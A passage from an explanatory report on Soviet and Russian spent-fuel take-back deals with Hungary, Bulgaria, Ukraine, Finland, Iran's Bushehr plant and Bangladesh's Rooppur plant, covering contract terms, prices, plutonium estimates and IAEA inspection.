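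The government set out the details in July in Decree 773, which Cochran and colleagues reprint in English. Customers now had to take back the solid waste from reprocessing, unless Russia had a use for it. They also had to show they could handle the waste safely. The decree did not specify what would happen to liquid waste.

Chuen gives the deadline as 30 days and Kudrik as 30 years. The decree itself lets each contract set the cooling time for the waste, up to a limit of 20 years.

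Under Decree 773, agreements between governments were also supposed to include Russia's duty to accept fuel from plants that the Soviet Union had helped to build and from new plants of Russian design. But Minatom was to decide each year how much fuel Russia would accept, taking account of plant capacity and environmental conditions, and to agree the amount with regional and local authorities. A customer could therefore have a treaty obliging Russia to take its fuel without knowing how much Russia would take the following year.

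The decree also weakened security. It allowed Russia to return separated plutonium it did not want to a country without nuclear weapons, provided that the IAEA inspected all of that country's nuclear activities. Under the old arrangement with Finland, the plutonium had stayed in the Soviet Union. Minatom had made waste return a condition partly to answer critics at home, but the same principle allowed plutonium, the most dangerous product, to be returned too.

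Parliament finally legalized imports of spent fuel in July 2001 by distinguishing it from radioactive waste. Under the new rules, the fuel's owner kept title to the waste and had the right to take it back. Chuen points out that the law did not explicitly prevent Russia from storing the fuel forever.

### Hungary's waste in a Russian court

Hungary wanted to keep returning its spent fuel. Its storage pool was close to full in 1994, and it had nowhere else to store the fuel. That year Hungary and Russia signed a protocol to the 1966 agreement and then a contract. The first load under the contract left in January 1995.

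Hungary paid Russia about $10 million per shipment. Cochran and colleagues put the first load at about 110 tonnes, which would make the price about $90 per kilogram. But a Bulgarian train in 1998 carried about 29 tonnes. If Hungary's shipments were that size, it paid about $340 per kilogram, close to the $330 that Ukraine paid in 1999.

Hungary's contract allowed Mayak to bury the waste, but Decree 773 then required Russia to send it back. In 1996 Hungary asked Russia to keep the waste for a transitional period while it considered building a repository. "We simply can't store it," a Paks spokesman said, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Waste refusal*. The governor of Chelyabinsk, the region that includes Mayak, supported the request because he expected reprocessing there to stop without the Hungarian contract. Three Russian agencies agreed to an exception, and the government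 approved it in October 1998.

Two Russian environmental groups challenged the approval in the Supreme Court. The following account is from Talevlin (2004), who directed one of the groups and is therefore not a neutral witness. The government's lawyers argued that Russia had inherited a treaty obligation to keep the waste, and that the constitution gives treaties priority over national law. But in the preamble to their own document, the agencies admitted that neither the 1966 agreement nor the 1994 protocol clearly settled whether Russia had to keep the waste.

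In February 2002 the court annulled the approval, and the government later lost its appeal. About 30 tonnes of fuel had reached Mayak under the exception before the war in Yugoslavia interrupted the trains. Another 370 tonnes, containing about 3.3 tonnes of plutonium, stayed in Hungary. The arrangement might have survived if the treaty had included a sentence about the waste.

Mayak could not have complied with Decree 773 anyway. Its chief engineer testified that the plant had mixed the Hungarian waste with other waste and could not separate it. Russia also had no containers or railway wagons for sending it back.

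Hungary and Russia tried again in April 2004, two days before Hungary joined the European Union. Ozharovsky (2013), in *Hungary readying to send Paks spent fuel to Russia*, quotes the new protocol, under which Hungary "delivers" and Russia "accepts" all Russian-made fuel used at Paks, after at least five years of cooling, for temporary storage and then reprocessing. The wording is very close to the sentence that Russia and Iran adopted the following year, and it also sets no deadline.

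The only Paks fuel that seems to have moved under the new protocol is 30 assemblies, containing just over four tonnes of fuel, that broke apart during a cleaning accident in 2003. World Nuclear News' *Damaged Paks fuel sent to Russia* reports their transfer to Mayak. Hungary badly wanted to be rid of them. It has kept its ordinary spent fuel, which it can now store, even though the protocol as written obliges it to deliver everything.

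### Bulgaria and Ukraine keep paying

Bulgaria had less choice because its pools were filling up and it had no adequate alternative. It renewed its contract with Russia in November 1997, and the first train left in September 1998 with 240 assemblies. The price was $640 per kilogram, or $18.7 million, not including insurance and transit.

Transit was also a problem. Moldova's parliament opposed the shipment, and Moldova eventually allowed only one. Bulgaria also had to deal with Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, and began negotiating with Romania about another route. Meanwhile Russia's atomic energy minister, Yevgeny Adamov, suggested raising the price to $1,000. About ten years earlier, Bulgaria had paid nothing. Without shipments, it expected all its stores to be full by 2001.

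Ukraine resumed its shipments under new contracts after the 1992 stoppage. Its VVER-1000 fuel went to the storage facility at Zheleznogorsk, in Krasnoyarsk territory. In October 1998 the territory's governor, Aleksandr Lebed, told the Russian prime minister that he would let in no more fuel unless the price rose from $285 to $500 per kilogram. Nilsen (1998) reports that Lebed turned away a shipment from the Zaporizhzhia plant. Lebed's deputy complained that Ukraine had been paying its debts in vegetable oil and other food.

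Lebed controlled the place where the fuel was going, although he was not a party to any agreement with Ukraine. He seems to have gained little from that control, since the disputed $45 increase of 1999 was only about a fifth of what he had demanded.

Ukraine also had to take back the waste from reprocessing. By 2018 Russia held 3,360 tonnes of Ukrainian spent fuel, which had been arriving since 1993, according to Bellona (2018). Rosatom said it had not yet reprocessed this fuel and did not expect to return any waste before 2025. Ukraine has no waste to take back until Russia reprocesses the fuel.

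### Finland ends the arrangement

Finland, the buyer, stopped the shipments itself. Its parliament amended the Nuclear Energy Act in 1994 to ban exports and imports of nuclear waste, including spent fuel, with a temporary exception for the Loviisa plant. The last train carrying spent fuel left in December 1996.

For years Finns had regarded Loviisa as the model for handling spent fuel. When TVO applied to start its reactors in the late 1970s, people asked why it could not send its fuel abroad as IVO did. Opinion changed after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Around 1988 Finns learned that the trains carrying Loviisa's spent fuel went to Mayak, which also made plutonium for weapons. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that a serious waste accident had happened there in 1957.

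Kaijser and Högselius say the main motive for the ban was ethical, as Finns had come to think that a country should look after its own waste. Their account also includes a more self-interested reason. Finland was negotiating to join the European Union, and some politicians feared that its stable bedrock would attract waste from the rest of Europe. Finland would find it harder to refuse imports if it was exporting waste itself.

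IVO lobbied to keep the exports, which were much cheaper. Staff from IVO and the safety authority had visited Mayak and found the criticism largely unfounded, though people at IVO disagreed among themselves. But TVO had been working on disposal in Finnish rock since the late 1970s, so parliament could end the exports knowing that an alternative was being developed. IVO joined TVO's project through a new company, Posiva, in which it took a 40 percent share.

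Finland does not appear to have broken a promise. The two sides had renegotiated the contract every five years, and it was due to expire in 1996. Russia lost a paying customer, and about 30 tonnes of fuel a year, containing some 270 kg of plutonium, stayed in Finland. Finland's non-proliferation record made that easy to accept, but the Soviet Union might have had more trouble accepting it from a country it distrusted.

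### What failed, and where the fuel is now

Cost ended the Czechoslovak shipments, and the country's split made it hard to restart them on the old terms. Slovakia insisted that the Czech Republic take back the Dukovany fuel stored at Bohunice, so the Czechs hurried to build a dry store. They signed a framework agreement on reprocessing with Russia in December 1994, but an official said that it had "no commercial aspect". Slovakia signed a letter of intent to reprocess fuel from its new plant at Mochovce. Kudrik listed both countries among Mayak's customers in 1998, although Cochran and colleagues had described no commercial contract with either.

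Lithuania's spent fuel stayed at Ignalina because no plant could treat it profitably, and Lithuania now has to look after it. In Finland, the buyer no longer wanted to continue the returns. Spent fuel from Loviisa is now stored at the plant until it can be buried at Olkiluoto, where Posiva has built a repository and applied at the end of 2021 for a license to operate it.

Hungary's case is harder to attribute to one cause. Russian law blocked the 370 tonnes, but a Hungarian environmental campaigner quoted by Ozharovsky thought rising prices had also contributed. Hungary had been building a dry store since the mid-1990s in case Russia refused its fuel. The Stimson Center's *Spent Nuclear Fuel in Hungary* puts the store's maximum planned capacity at 17,743 assemblies. Once the store existed, the 2004 protocol had little practical effect, because Hungary no longer needed to send its fuel to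 Russia and Russia apparently did not insist.

The protocol may soon cover less of the fuel used at Paks, because it applies only to fuel made in Russia. In November 2025 Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, said he expected the American company Westinghouse to supply Paks from 2028 or 2029, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *Szijjarto* (2025). He also said Hungary was negotiating with another American company over spent fuel storage. Hungary would have no duty under the protocol to return the American fuel.

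Bulgaria paused its spent fuel shipments because of the price and resumed them because it lacked storage. Bulgaria and Ukraine were both still exporting spent fuel well into the 2000s. By 2018 Ukraine's contracts were ending and it was planning its own central storage facility.

Ukraine is the largest success for take-back if the aim is to move plutonium. At 9 kg per tonne, the 3,360 tonnes of its spent fuel in Russia contain about 30 tonnes of plutonium, or nearly 3,800 significant quantities. Russia achieved this by storing the fuel and has reprocessed none of it. Russia still owes Ukraine the waste, but since the invasion in February 2022 it is hard to imagine the two governments arranging the rail shipments.

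## Bushehr, where the return clause came after the sale

Russia signed a contract in 1995 to build a nuclear plant for Iran at Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf, but obtained a clause requiring the return of spent fuel only in 2005. The Soviet Union had made return part of the deal when it agreed to build plants. Bushehr's one working reactor, a VVER-1000, joined the grid in 2011, and none of its spent fuel seems to have gone to Russia.

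### A plant sold without a return clause

Russia and Iran signed their agreement on 25 August 1992. The Russian text, available on FAOLEX as *Соглашение между Правительством Российской Федерации и Правительством Исламской Республики Иран* ("Agreement between the Russian and Iranian governments"), committed Russia to supply finished fuel assemblies for as long as the plant operated. It provided for Russian organizations to take home any equipment they brought in temporarily, but had no such provision for spent fuel.

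Article 9 gave Russia a consent right much like the American one at Tarapur. Iran could not reprocess the nuclear material to extract plutonium, or send it abroad, without Russia's agreement. Iran also guaranteed that the material would serve no military purpose and would stay under IAEA safeguards, but it could keep the fuel indefinitely.

In January 1995 Russia and Iran concluded an $800 million contract to finish a reactor that a German company had begun at Bushehr in the 1970s and abandoned after the Iranian revolution. Their nuclear chiefs also signed a protocol that left the terms and price of the fuel to a later agreement. Iran Watch's copy, *Protocol of Negotiations Between Iran and Russia, Signed by Mikhailov and Amrollakhi* (1995), is missing a few lines, but the rest does not mention spent fuel. The two countries concluded a ten-year fuel contract that August.

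Russia was in a poor position to ask for the fuel back at the time. *Russian-Iranian Nuclear Cooperation* (Parrish and Wehling, 1998) reported that Russian environmental law seemed to rule out accepting it. Russian officials also had not made clear, according to the paper, whether they would take the fuel or which reprocessing products they might send back to Iran.

The second uncertainty was more serious. Under Decree 773 of July 1995, Russia could have sent separated plutonium back to Iran, where the IAEA was supposed to inspect all nuclear activities. A return clause on those terms could have been worse than none, because Iran might have received plutonium without having to separate it itself.

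Russia promised the United States that it would take the fuel back, but that promise did not bind Iran. Kucia's *Russia, Iran Finalize Spent Fuel Agreement* reports that Russia told the Americans it would import and reprocess the fuel to ease their worries about proliferation.

### The assurances and the leak

By 2002 Russian officials were describing the return of the fuel as settled. Aleksandr Rumyantsev, the atomic energy minister, said on television that Russia had "agreed with Iran" on it, and he had said something similar the previous November. On 24 June his deputy, Valery Lebedev, said that the agreement on the plant already contained a return provision, according to AFP, and that the fuel would cool in Iran for three years before going to Siberia.

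Lebedev was answering Greenpeace, which had obtained internal Minatom documents. Bellona also saw the documents and quoted a paper that Minatom had written for the Kremlin. In it, the ministry acknowledged that the question of spent fuel "is absent in the agreement" and that negotiations on its return were continuing. The text of the 1992 agreement shows that the leaked paper was right and Lebedev was wrong. Rumyantsev then publicly admitted that the two sides were still negotiating.

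Rumyantsev had told an audience in Washington that a power plant could become a source of proliferation once enough spent fuel had built up there. Minatom also had a commercial reason to settle the matter. It hoped to earn $20 billion over ten years by importing other countries' spent fuel, but much of that fuel could not be moved without American consent. According to the leaked papers, the United States had long made its cooperation conditional on Russia ending its nuclear work with Iran.

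The Americans then softened their position. The Arms Control Association's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement* reports that in July 2002 they told Russia they would not publicly object to the reactor if Russia reduced the risks, for example by requiring the fuel's return. Iran could see that Russia now had a strong reason to get the clause.

In August a senior Minatom official told Digges (2002), a reporter for Bellona, that the ministry had drawn up documents to ensure the fuel's return. A spokesman expected Iran to sign them by the end of the month, but it did not. He could not say whether Russia would charge for taking the fuel. In late December Rumyantsev agreed on a text with Iranian officials in Tehran, but again they did not sign it. He hoped to sign it within a month, but that took more than two years.

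### Iran's claim to own the fuel

Iran claimed that it would own the fuel and that Russia would have to pay to get it back. The claim became public in April 2003, when Rumyantsev accepted it. Kudrik quoted him as saying, "We support them on it."

Iran had a good case that it owned the fuel. The 1992 agreement provided for Russia to supply fuel, did not mention a lease, and gave Russia no right to take the fuel back. Russia was asking Iran to give up its property under a term that was not in the original agreement, so Iran could reasonably ask for something in return.

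The fuel may not have been worth anything, since Ukraine was paying Russia to take the same kind. But Minatom had promoted spent fuel to Russians as a resource, so it could hardly tell Iran that this fuel was a liability.

Kudrik suggested two explanations for Rumyantsev's concession. Minatom might have mismanaged the contracts, since a lease would have avoided the problem. Or Iran might have understood that Minatom would have to accept its terms. Both are probably partly right, but the second seems to have mattered more by 2003, because Russia had publicly promised that the fuel would come back, which allowed Iran to demand payment for its cooperation.

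Russia's main leverage was the first load of fuel. Interfax quoted a Minatom official as saying in September 2002 that Russia would supply none until Iran signed a return agreement (Digges 2002). The threat was serious because Iran could not yet fuel the reactor by itself. The clause came after the sale of the plant but before delivery of the fuel.

The threat took a long time to work because the plant was late. In 2002 Minatom expected it to start operating in 2003 or 2004, but by early 2005 the date had slipped to late 2006. The plant didn't need its first fuel until about six months before start-up, so Iran lost little by refusing to sign while the reactor was unfinished.

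The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* attributes a two-year delay to Iran's reluctance to return the fuel without payment. That may be right for the fuel agreement, but construction was behind schedule anyway, so the dispute may have delayed the reactor itself by much less than two years.

### The protocol of February 2005

Rumyantsev and Gholamreza Aghazadeh, an Iranian vice president, signed the fuel deal at the plant on 27 February 2005. It covered a ten-year supply of fresh fuel and the return of spent fuel. The protocol adding the duties of transfer and acceptance to Article 5 took effect the same day. DW's *Iran Signs Russian Nuclear Deal* (2005) described the return as a condition of the fuel supply and a concession to Western concerns.

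The governments kept the timing and costs confidential, and press reports disagreed about who would pay. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Iran would finance the return, but Digges (2005) wrote that the two sides still disagreed. If Iran did agree to pay, it had given up a great deal since 2003. Digges' account seems at least as likely, because the published sentence contains no price and both governments had reasons to announce a deal before they had settled everything.

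Estimates of the timing also varied. A Russian government expert told the Arms Control Association that no spent fuel would go back before 2011. He assumed the reactor would start in late 2006 and the fuel would need two years to cool. Other Russian officials had told the Americans that cooling would take three to five years. Nuclear Engineering International expected the return in "around 10 years".

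The reactor started about five years late, which moves the expert's date to around 2016. If the spent fuel had to cool for five years instead of two, the date would be 2019. Even if the ten-year period reported in the trade press ran from start-up rather than from the signing, it ended in 2021.

The clause had a diplomatic effect long before any fuel was due to be returned. The Bush administration did not publicly criticize the deal, and a State Department spokesman spoke of a "convergence" of American and Russian views on Iran. Brookings' *Iran's Nuclear Power Plant* treated the fuel's return to Russia as a fact in arguing that Bushehr had never been the real threat. In 2015 a Rosatom spokesman recalled that "all worries were gone" after the signing, according to TASS's *Returning spent nuclear fuel to Russia from Iran envisaged in agreements*.

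That spokesman spoke just after Russia and Iran agreed on eight more reactors, and TASS reported that their spent fuel would also go to Russia. The FAO database's English abstract of the protocol for these reactors mentions a lifetime supply of fuel but not its return. The abstract may leave out some terms, but Russian officials had been wrong about such a provision before.

Russia delivered 82 tonnes of fuel for the first loading between December 2007 and January 2008, nearly three years after Iran signed. IAEA inspectors verified the shipments and put seals on the assemblies, according to NTI's *Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant (BNPP)*. Operators finished loading the reactor in November 2010 but had to remove the fuel because a broken pump had spread metal particles through the cooling system. They reloaded it in April 2011.

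### Where the fuel is now

On 3 March 2026, a few days into the American and Israeli war on Iran, Rosatom's head, Aleksei Likhachev, said the Bushehr reactor held 72 tonnes of fuel and the plant held another 210 tonnes of spent fuel. He was warning about the consequences of a strike, and TASS's *IN BRIEF* does not record him mentioning the return clause.

Gorchakov (2026), an analyst at Bellona, estimates that 210 tonnes is roughly what a VVER-1000 would have discharged since 2011, and concludes that the fuel had been accumulating in Iran despite the agreement.

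A rough estimate seems at first to contradict him. A VVER-1000 running at 70 percent of full output discharges about 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, or 280 tonnes over 14 years. That would leave 70 tonnes missing, which might suggest that Russia had collected them.

But Bushehr has run at well below 70 percent. Sokolski, in *Something to Talk About*, a commentary by the head of an American non-proliferation group, gives the reactor's total heat output from IAEA records as 7,851,750 megawatt-days. A VVER-1000 produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so:

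7,851,750 ÷ (3,000 × 365 × 0.7) = 10.2 years at 70 percent output

10.2 years × 20 tonnes = about 205 tonnes

At 19 to 21 tonnes a year, the total is 195 to 215 tonnes, which fits Gorchakov's inference well. The calculation rules out regular returns, though not a shipment of one or two casks.

Neither Russia, Iran nor the IAEA seems to have said publicly that any spent fuel has left. Sokolski writes that Russia promised to remove it and "never did". In May 2026 Likhachev promised that Rosatom would meet all its obligations to supply fuel and spare parts, and noted that Iran legally owns the reactor. TASS's *Rosatom to fulfill all obligations to supply spare parts, fuel for Bushehr* reports nothing from him about removing spent fuel.

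At 9 kg per tonne, the 210 tonnes contain about 1,900 kg of plutonium, or 236 significant quantities. Sokolski calculates 2,100 kg from the reactor's heat output, with an allowance for the first load of fuel, which produced plutonium at a higher rate. His total slightly overstates the plutonium in the storage pool because some must still be in the reactor.

### Why nobody has moved it

The need to cool spent fuel explains part of the stock. If the reactor discharged the 210 tonnes evenly over 14 years, about 75 tonnes would be less than five years old. The other 135 tonnes, which contain about 1,200 kg of plutonium, would have cooled for longer than any of the Russian officials thought necessary.

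The missing deadline in Article 5 matters more, because without a date it is hard to accuse either country of breaking the article. The confidential contract may contain a date, but neither government has publicly complained that the other missed it. Iran stated in the 2015 nuclear deal that it intended to ship out all its spent fuel, although the deal did not name Bushehr.

Sanctions and debt may have obstructed the fuel's return. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Iran's arrears, made worse by Western banking sanctions, reached €500 million and delayed the construction of two more reactors at the site. Payment for returning the fuel would have been awkward to transfer, whichever country owed it. But Rosatom kept supplying the working reactor with fresh fuel during the same period, so the two countries could evidently arrange and pay for nuclear shipments when they wanted to.

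The spent fuel has most likely stayed in Iran because neither Iran nor Russia pressed the other to move it. Iran stalled over the return clause for more than two years, which suggests that it was reluctant in principle, or at least that it wanted a good price. Russia already had thousands of tonnes of VVER-1000 fuel in storage and would gain little from another 210, especially if it had to pay for them. It had also received the clause's main diplomatic benefit when Iran signed. There is no public evidence that Iran has refused a Russian request for the fuel, though a quiet refusal would be hard to detect from outside.

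War explains very little of the delay, because Israel and the United States first attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, after even the longest timetable had run out. The war has since made removal harder. Iran reported that projectiles struck the grounds of the Bushehr plant on 17, 24 and 27 March 2026, without causing damage. Russia had 639 citizens there in early March. By 13 April it was withdrawing all but 20 of its staff, according to AFP's *Almost all Russian staff pulled from Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026).

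Article 10 of the 1992 agreement covers wartime. It requires the two governments to consult immediately if hostilities disrupt their work and to agree on measures to limit the damage, but it does not cancel anyone's duties. In early March, Likhachev could not have held such a consultation with his usual counterparts, because Iran's nuclear leadership was not answering calls or emails.

The war also showed that leaving spent fuel at the plant is dangerous even if no one turns it into bombs. If Russia had collected everything older than five years, the plant would have held about 75 tonnes of spent fuel instead of 210 when the projectiles landed. The danger would have fallen by less than those numbers suggest, since older fuel is less radioactive, but there would have been less material to scatter.

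By late September, 80 Russian specialists were back at the site working on the new reactors, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Лихачев* (2026). Six more had arrived for a planned maintenance outage at the operating reactor. Operators usually refuel during such outages. If they replaced a third of the core, they added another 24 tonnes to the pool.

### Inspection without removal

Iran may not reprocess the fuel without Russian consent, and the IAEA inspects the plant. Inspectors can count the assemblies, check seals and review camera recordings. None of this physically prevents Iran from taking the fuel, but Iran would have to expect to be found out. Iran has no known reprocessing plant, although it has done related experiments.

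Analysts disagree about how much warning the inspections would give. Sokolski notes that the cameras normally record for 90 days before inspectors see the footage, and argues that this is long enough to divert fuel and make a bomb. His timetable relies on a 1977 American study of a small, simple reprocessing plant. Such a plant could fit in a warehouse, would take up to six months to build, and could separate its first bomb's worth of plutonium after ten days of operation.

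Ninety days would be enough only if Iran had already built that plant in secret and prepared everything else. The Iranian scholar Sasan Karimi has argued the danger is overstated, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Iran nuclear plant debate revives calls for tighter spent fuel safeguards* (2026). Gorchakov also considers military use highly unlikely, because the plutonium is poorly suited to weapons and difficult to extract. Sokolski's scenario would be hard to carry out, but it is not absurd for a government that has just lost its enrichment plants.

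The war has stretched the interval between inspections well beyond 90 days. The IAEA (2025) reported two inspections at Bushehr in late August 2025, when it had access to no other safeguarded facility in Iran. Iran had not sent it updated nuclear accounts for any facility since the June attacks, so inspectors could look at the fuel but had no recent records to compare it with. In February 2026 the agency stopped all field inspections in Iran. It returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). If Sokolski is right that inspectors had not visited since August, the gap was about nine months.

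Even so, inspections have fared better at Bushehr than anywhere else in Iran. In November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of every nuclear site that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was. Two days after that report, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman said inspections at Bushehr were continuing under both the contract with Russia and Iran's safeguards obligations (Telyashev, *В МИД Ирана заявили, что инспекции МАГАТЭ на АЭС "Бушер" проводятся регулярно* ["Iran's foreign ministry says IAEA inspections at Bushehr are regular"], 2026).

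Gorchakov's explanation is that Iran has nothing to hide at Bushehr. Iran's dependence on Russian fuel and parts may be another reason. The agreement with Russia would also require inspection even if Iran left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA inspects Iran's other facilities. But Russia would have to enforce that requirement while the plutonium was in Iran.

A return duty would not have removed every risk either, because spent fuel has to cool before it can be shipped. Sokolski (2026), in *Blocking Iran's Other Option*, recalls that in late 2012 Iran shut the reactor down and removed all of its fuel, which held enough plutonium for roughly 20 bombs. The plutonium was closer to weapons-grade than usual because the fuel had spent so little time in the reactor. The Pentagon sent drones to make sure the fuel stayed at the plant, and Iran later put it back. Even a strict clause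 would not have required Iran to return any of that fuel for years.

Sokolski wants cameras to send pictures to the IAEA every few minutes during that early period. Iran has previously refused such cameras at Bushehr. For older fuel, he proposes shipping it to Russia after 36 months of cooling, with Saudi Arabia or another Gulf state paying. This would set a date and a payer, which Russia and Iran left out of Article 5 in 2005.

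## Rooppur, and why some buyers want a return clause and others refuse it

Iran bargained for more than two years before it agreed to give up the spent fuel from Bushehr. Bangladesh wanted its spent fuel taken away from the start, and its science ministry has said this is why it bought a Russian plant. Rosatom is building two VVER-1200 reactors at Rooppur, on the Ganges about 160 km from Dhaka. The VVER-1200 is a newer and larger design than the VVER-1000. The first reactor started up only in October 2026, so there is no spent fuel to send back yet.

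### A promise in 2011 and a bill in 2016

Moscow offered to take fuel back from Bangladesh before Rosatom existed, but nothing came of the offer. WISE International, an anti-nuclear information service, records that in December 1984 Moscow offered to finance a 440 MW reactor and to supply and take back its fuel, at an estimated price of $600 million.

Russia and Bangladesh signed the Rooppur agreement on 2 November 2011, but accounts of its fuel terms differ. World Nuclear News' *Russia agrees to build Bangladeshi nuclear* (2011) reported that Russia would take the fuel back for "long-term management and permanent disposal". The IAEA's profile of Bangladesh describes a weaker commitment, that Russia "will cooperate" on "repossession of spent fuel". Topychkanov (2017), in *Why the Bangladeshi Public Has Concerns Over the Rooppur Nuclear Project*, read the agreement as committing Russia to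 take the fuel and transport it by its own means. But the Russian environmentalist Slivyak (2011) wrote that Rosatom had given only a verbal guarantee.

The legal term was probably not permanent disposal, because Russian law allowed spent fuel imports only for reprocessing, with storage beforehand. Slivyak objected that Russia could not reprocess VVER-1000 fuel at the time, so the fuel would in practice stay in storage. Mayak has since begun to receive such fuel, which weakens his legal point, but he was probably right that most of it would stay in storage.

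The 2011 text, whatever it contained, left Russia room to ask for a further agreement five years later. By then Bangladesh had signed a $12.65 billion construction contract, in December 2015, and accepted a Russian loan for 90 percent of it, in July 2016. In November 2016, *Russian team arrives soon to talk on spent fuel* (Begum, 2016) cited ministry sources as saying that Russia now wanted a separate agreement on "importing spent fuel from Bangladesh". The two sides had not yet discussed the cost of transporting the fuel.

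After a week in Russia, the science minister, Yeafes Osman, said there was "no confusion" and that both countries would uphold the 2011 agreement. But sources in his ministry told the same reporter that Moscow's shift would raise the cost of the project, according to *All confusion on spent fuel issue removed, claims Minister* (2016). The Independent's *Dhaka, Moscow okay draft agreement* (2017) cites ministry officials who said Russia had first given the impression that it would arrange the return itself, then refused once Bangladesh had signed some vital agreements, and finally offered to do it for an "excessive extra cost".

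The sources were mostly anonymous officials describing their own side's negotiation, and "refused" may be too strong. Russia also has a separate spent fuel agreement with Belarus, so asking for one was not in itself a retreat. The complaint about money is easier to believe, because Bangladesh had already committed itself to the plant and could hardly walk away over the fuel. At Rooppur the buyer needed the clause and the supplier asked to be paid for it, the reverse of what happened at Bushehr. In both cases, the country that needed a firm clause had left it until after the main contract.

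Bangladesh still had some bargaining power in 2017, because construction hadn't begun. The two sides initialed a draft in Dhaka in mid-March. At the same talks they agreed that their main task was to pour the first concrete on time, according to Interfax's *Russia, Bangladesh approve and initial agreement on Rooppur NPP spent fuel management* (2017). Bangladesh's cabinet approved the draft on 5 June, and Osman and Rosatom's head, Aleksei Likhachev, signed the agreement in Moscow on 30 August. Builders poured the first concrete three months later.

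### What Bangladesh obtained

At the signing, the ministry's top civil servant described the agreement as a framework for returning the fuel to Russia "for temporary technological storage, further reprocessing and management of the product of its reprocessing", according to Prothom Alo's *Dhaka, Moscow ink deal on return of nuclear waste*. Russia used similar language with Hungary in 2004 and Iran in 2005. The word "framework" suggests that much of the detail was still to come.

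The two governments left the price to be settled later. Two weeks before the signing, a Bangladeshi official expected further talks on the transport cost (Begum, *Accord on spent fuel likely by month-end*, 2017). Rosatom then announced that the parties planned to prepare and sign commercial contracts (The Independent, *Moscow-Dhaka reach deal on nuclear waste issue*, 2017). The physicists Ramana and Mian write in *The Rooppur Nuclear Power Plant* that Russia will be paid for taking the fuel, and they doubt that either government will ever publish the agreement.

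It's also unclear who will end up with the waste from reprocessing. "Management of the product" could mean that Russia keeps it, or only that Russia treats it before returning it to Bangladesh. A Rosatom director, Sergey Raykov, once told Begum that the company would take "all the waste to Russia", though he may not have meant it literally. He can't have been describing the plant's other radioactive waste. The IAEA profile gives an estimate of about 95 cubic metres of this other waste a year from each reactor, and the plant is to store its high-level waste on site for as long as it operates. Ramana and Mian also ask who will take the waste from demolishing the reactors, and nobody seems to have answered them.

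Officials have described the commitment with varying precision. At a ceremony for the first fuel delivery in October 2023, Sheikh Hasina, then prime minister, said that Russia "will take these spent fuel back to their country", according to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB. At the same ceremony, Vladimir Putin listed "handling nuclear waste" among Russia's obligations, according to Atom Media's *Remarks of President of Russia Vladimir Putin at the ceremony*. In May 2026 Zahedul Hasan, the head of the company that will run the plant, told Kundu in *Rooppur's journey from vision to reality* that the agreement covered "reprocessing or return arrangements". He may have been speaking loosely, but the word "or" suggests that return may not be certain.

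People who live near the plant know even less. A college teacher told The Daily Star (2026) that residents had heard Russia would take the fuel but had "no clear idea" how.

### How much fuel, and when

The quantities are public. A spokeswoman for Rosatom's construction arm, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, said that each reactor would discharge 42 assemblies a year, each containing 534 kg of fuel:

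42 assemblies × 534 kg = 22,428 kg, or about 22.4 tonnes a year per reactor

2 reactors × 22.4 tonnes = about 45 tonnes a year for the plant

At 9 kg of plutonium per tonne, a year's spent fuel from the plant contains about 400 kg, or 50 significant quantities. Its 84 assemblies would fill nearly five of the 18-assembly casks that Russia uses for VVER fuel. Reprocessing them would take up more than a third of Mayak's usual annual throughput. Russia will more likely store the fuel.

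At the $330 and $640 per kilogram that Ukraine and Bulgaria paid in the late 1990s, Bangladesh would pay roughly $15–29 million a year to send back its spent fuel, or $0.9–1.7 billion over the plant's planned 60-year life. Inflation and the shipping distance would raise these figures. A year's payment is small compared with the cost of the plant, but large enough for the two sides to dispute.

As of early December 2026, the first reactor was still being tested. It reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, on 11 October. It supplied 350 MW to the grid for eight and a half hours on 17 November and slightly less power for 31 hours from 23 November, according to bdnews24's *Rooppur receives last 12 fuel assemblies, completing two-year stock for plant* (2026). A ten-month trial comes before commercial operation. The second reactor's first load of fuel is already on site, as are 48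 assemblies for the first reactor's first refuelling.

That refuelling will follow an initial one-year cycle, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear fuel delivered for Bangladesh's second unit* (2026), so the first spent fuel should come out in late 2027, or in 2028 if the trial runs slowly. If it cools for three to five years, the range Russian officials gave for Bushehr, it could be shipped between about 2030 and 2033. But the IAEA profile allows up to ten years' storage at the plant, and Hasan expects the fuel to spend around ten years in the pools, so the first return is more likely to fall due in 2037 or 2038. By then the pools could hold some 400 tonnes of spent fuel containing about 3.6 tonnes of plutonium.

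The ten-year limit acts partly as a deadline, because operators who let the fuel accumulate past it would run short of storage space. It is weaker than a date in a treaty, since Bangladesh could add space by building a dry store, as Hungary did.

Returning the spent fuel will be harder than delivering the fresh fuel was. Fresh assemblies for the second reactor came from Siberia by cargo plane and then by road. Spent fuel needs far heavier casks, and Bangladesh has no land border with Russia, so it will probably have to travel by sea. *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports*, a study from the Polish research centre OSW, reports that Western restrictions on Russian vessels forced Rosatom to reorganise its deliveries to the site in 2023. Similar restrictions in the 2030s could delay the return even if both governments wanted it.

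Each country would have leverage if the other stalled. According to World Nuclear News' *Fuel supply contract for Bangladeshi plant*, Bangladesh has to buy its fuel from Rosatom's subsidiary TVEL for the plant's whole life, so Russia could threaten to withhold it. Bangladesh will still owe Russia a great deal of money for many years. It is due to start repaying the principal of the construction loan in September 2028, and it could withhold some payments if Russia left the spent fuel in its pools. That would put Bangladesh's credit and electricity at serious risk, so it is probably a last resort.

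The arrangement has outlasted the government that made it. Hasina resigned in August 2024 after a student-led uprising, an interim government kept the project going, and a government led by a rival party took office in February 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Bangladesh* (2026). That is encouraging, but none of these governments has had to ship any spent fuel. Ramana and Mian point out that 60 years before they wrote, Russia was part of the Soviet Union and Bangladesh was East Pakistan.

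### Did take-back win the contract?

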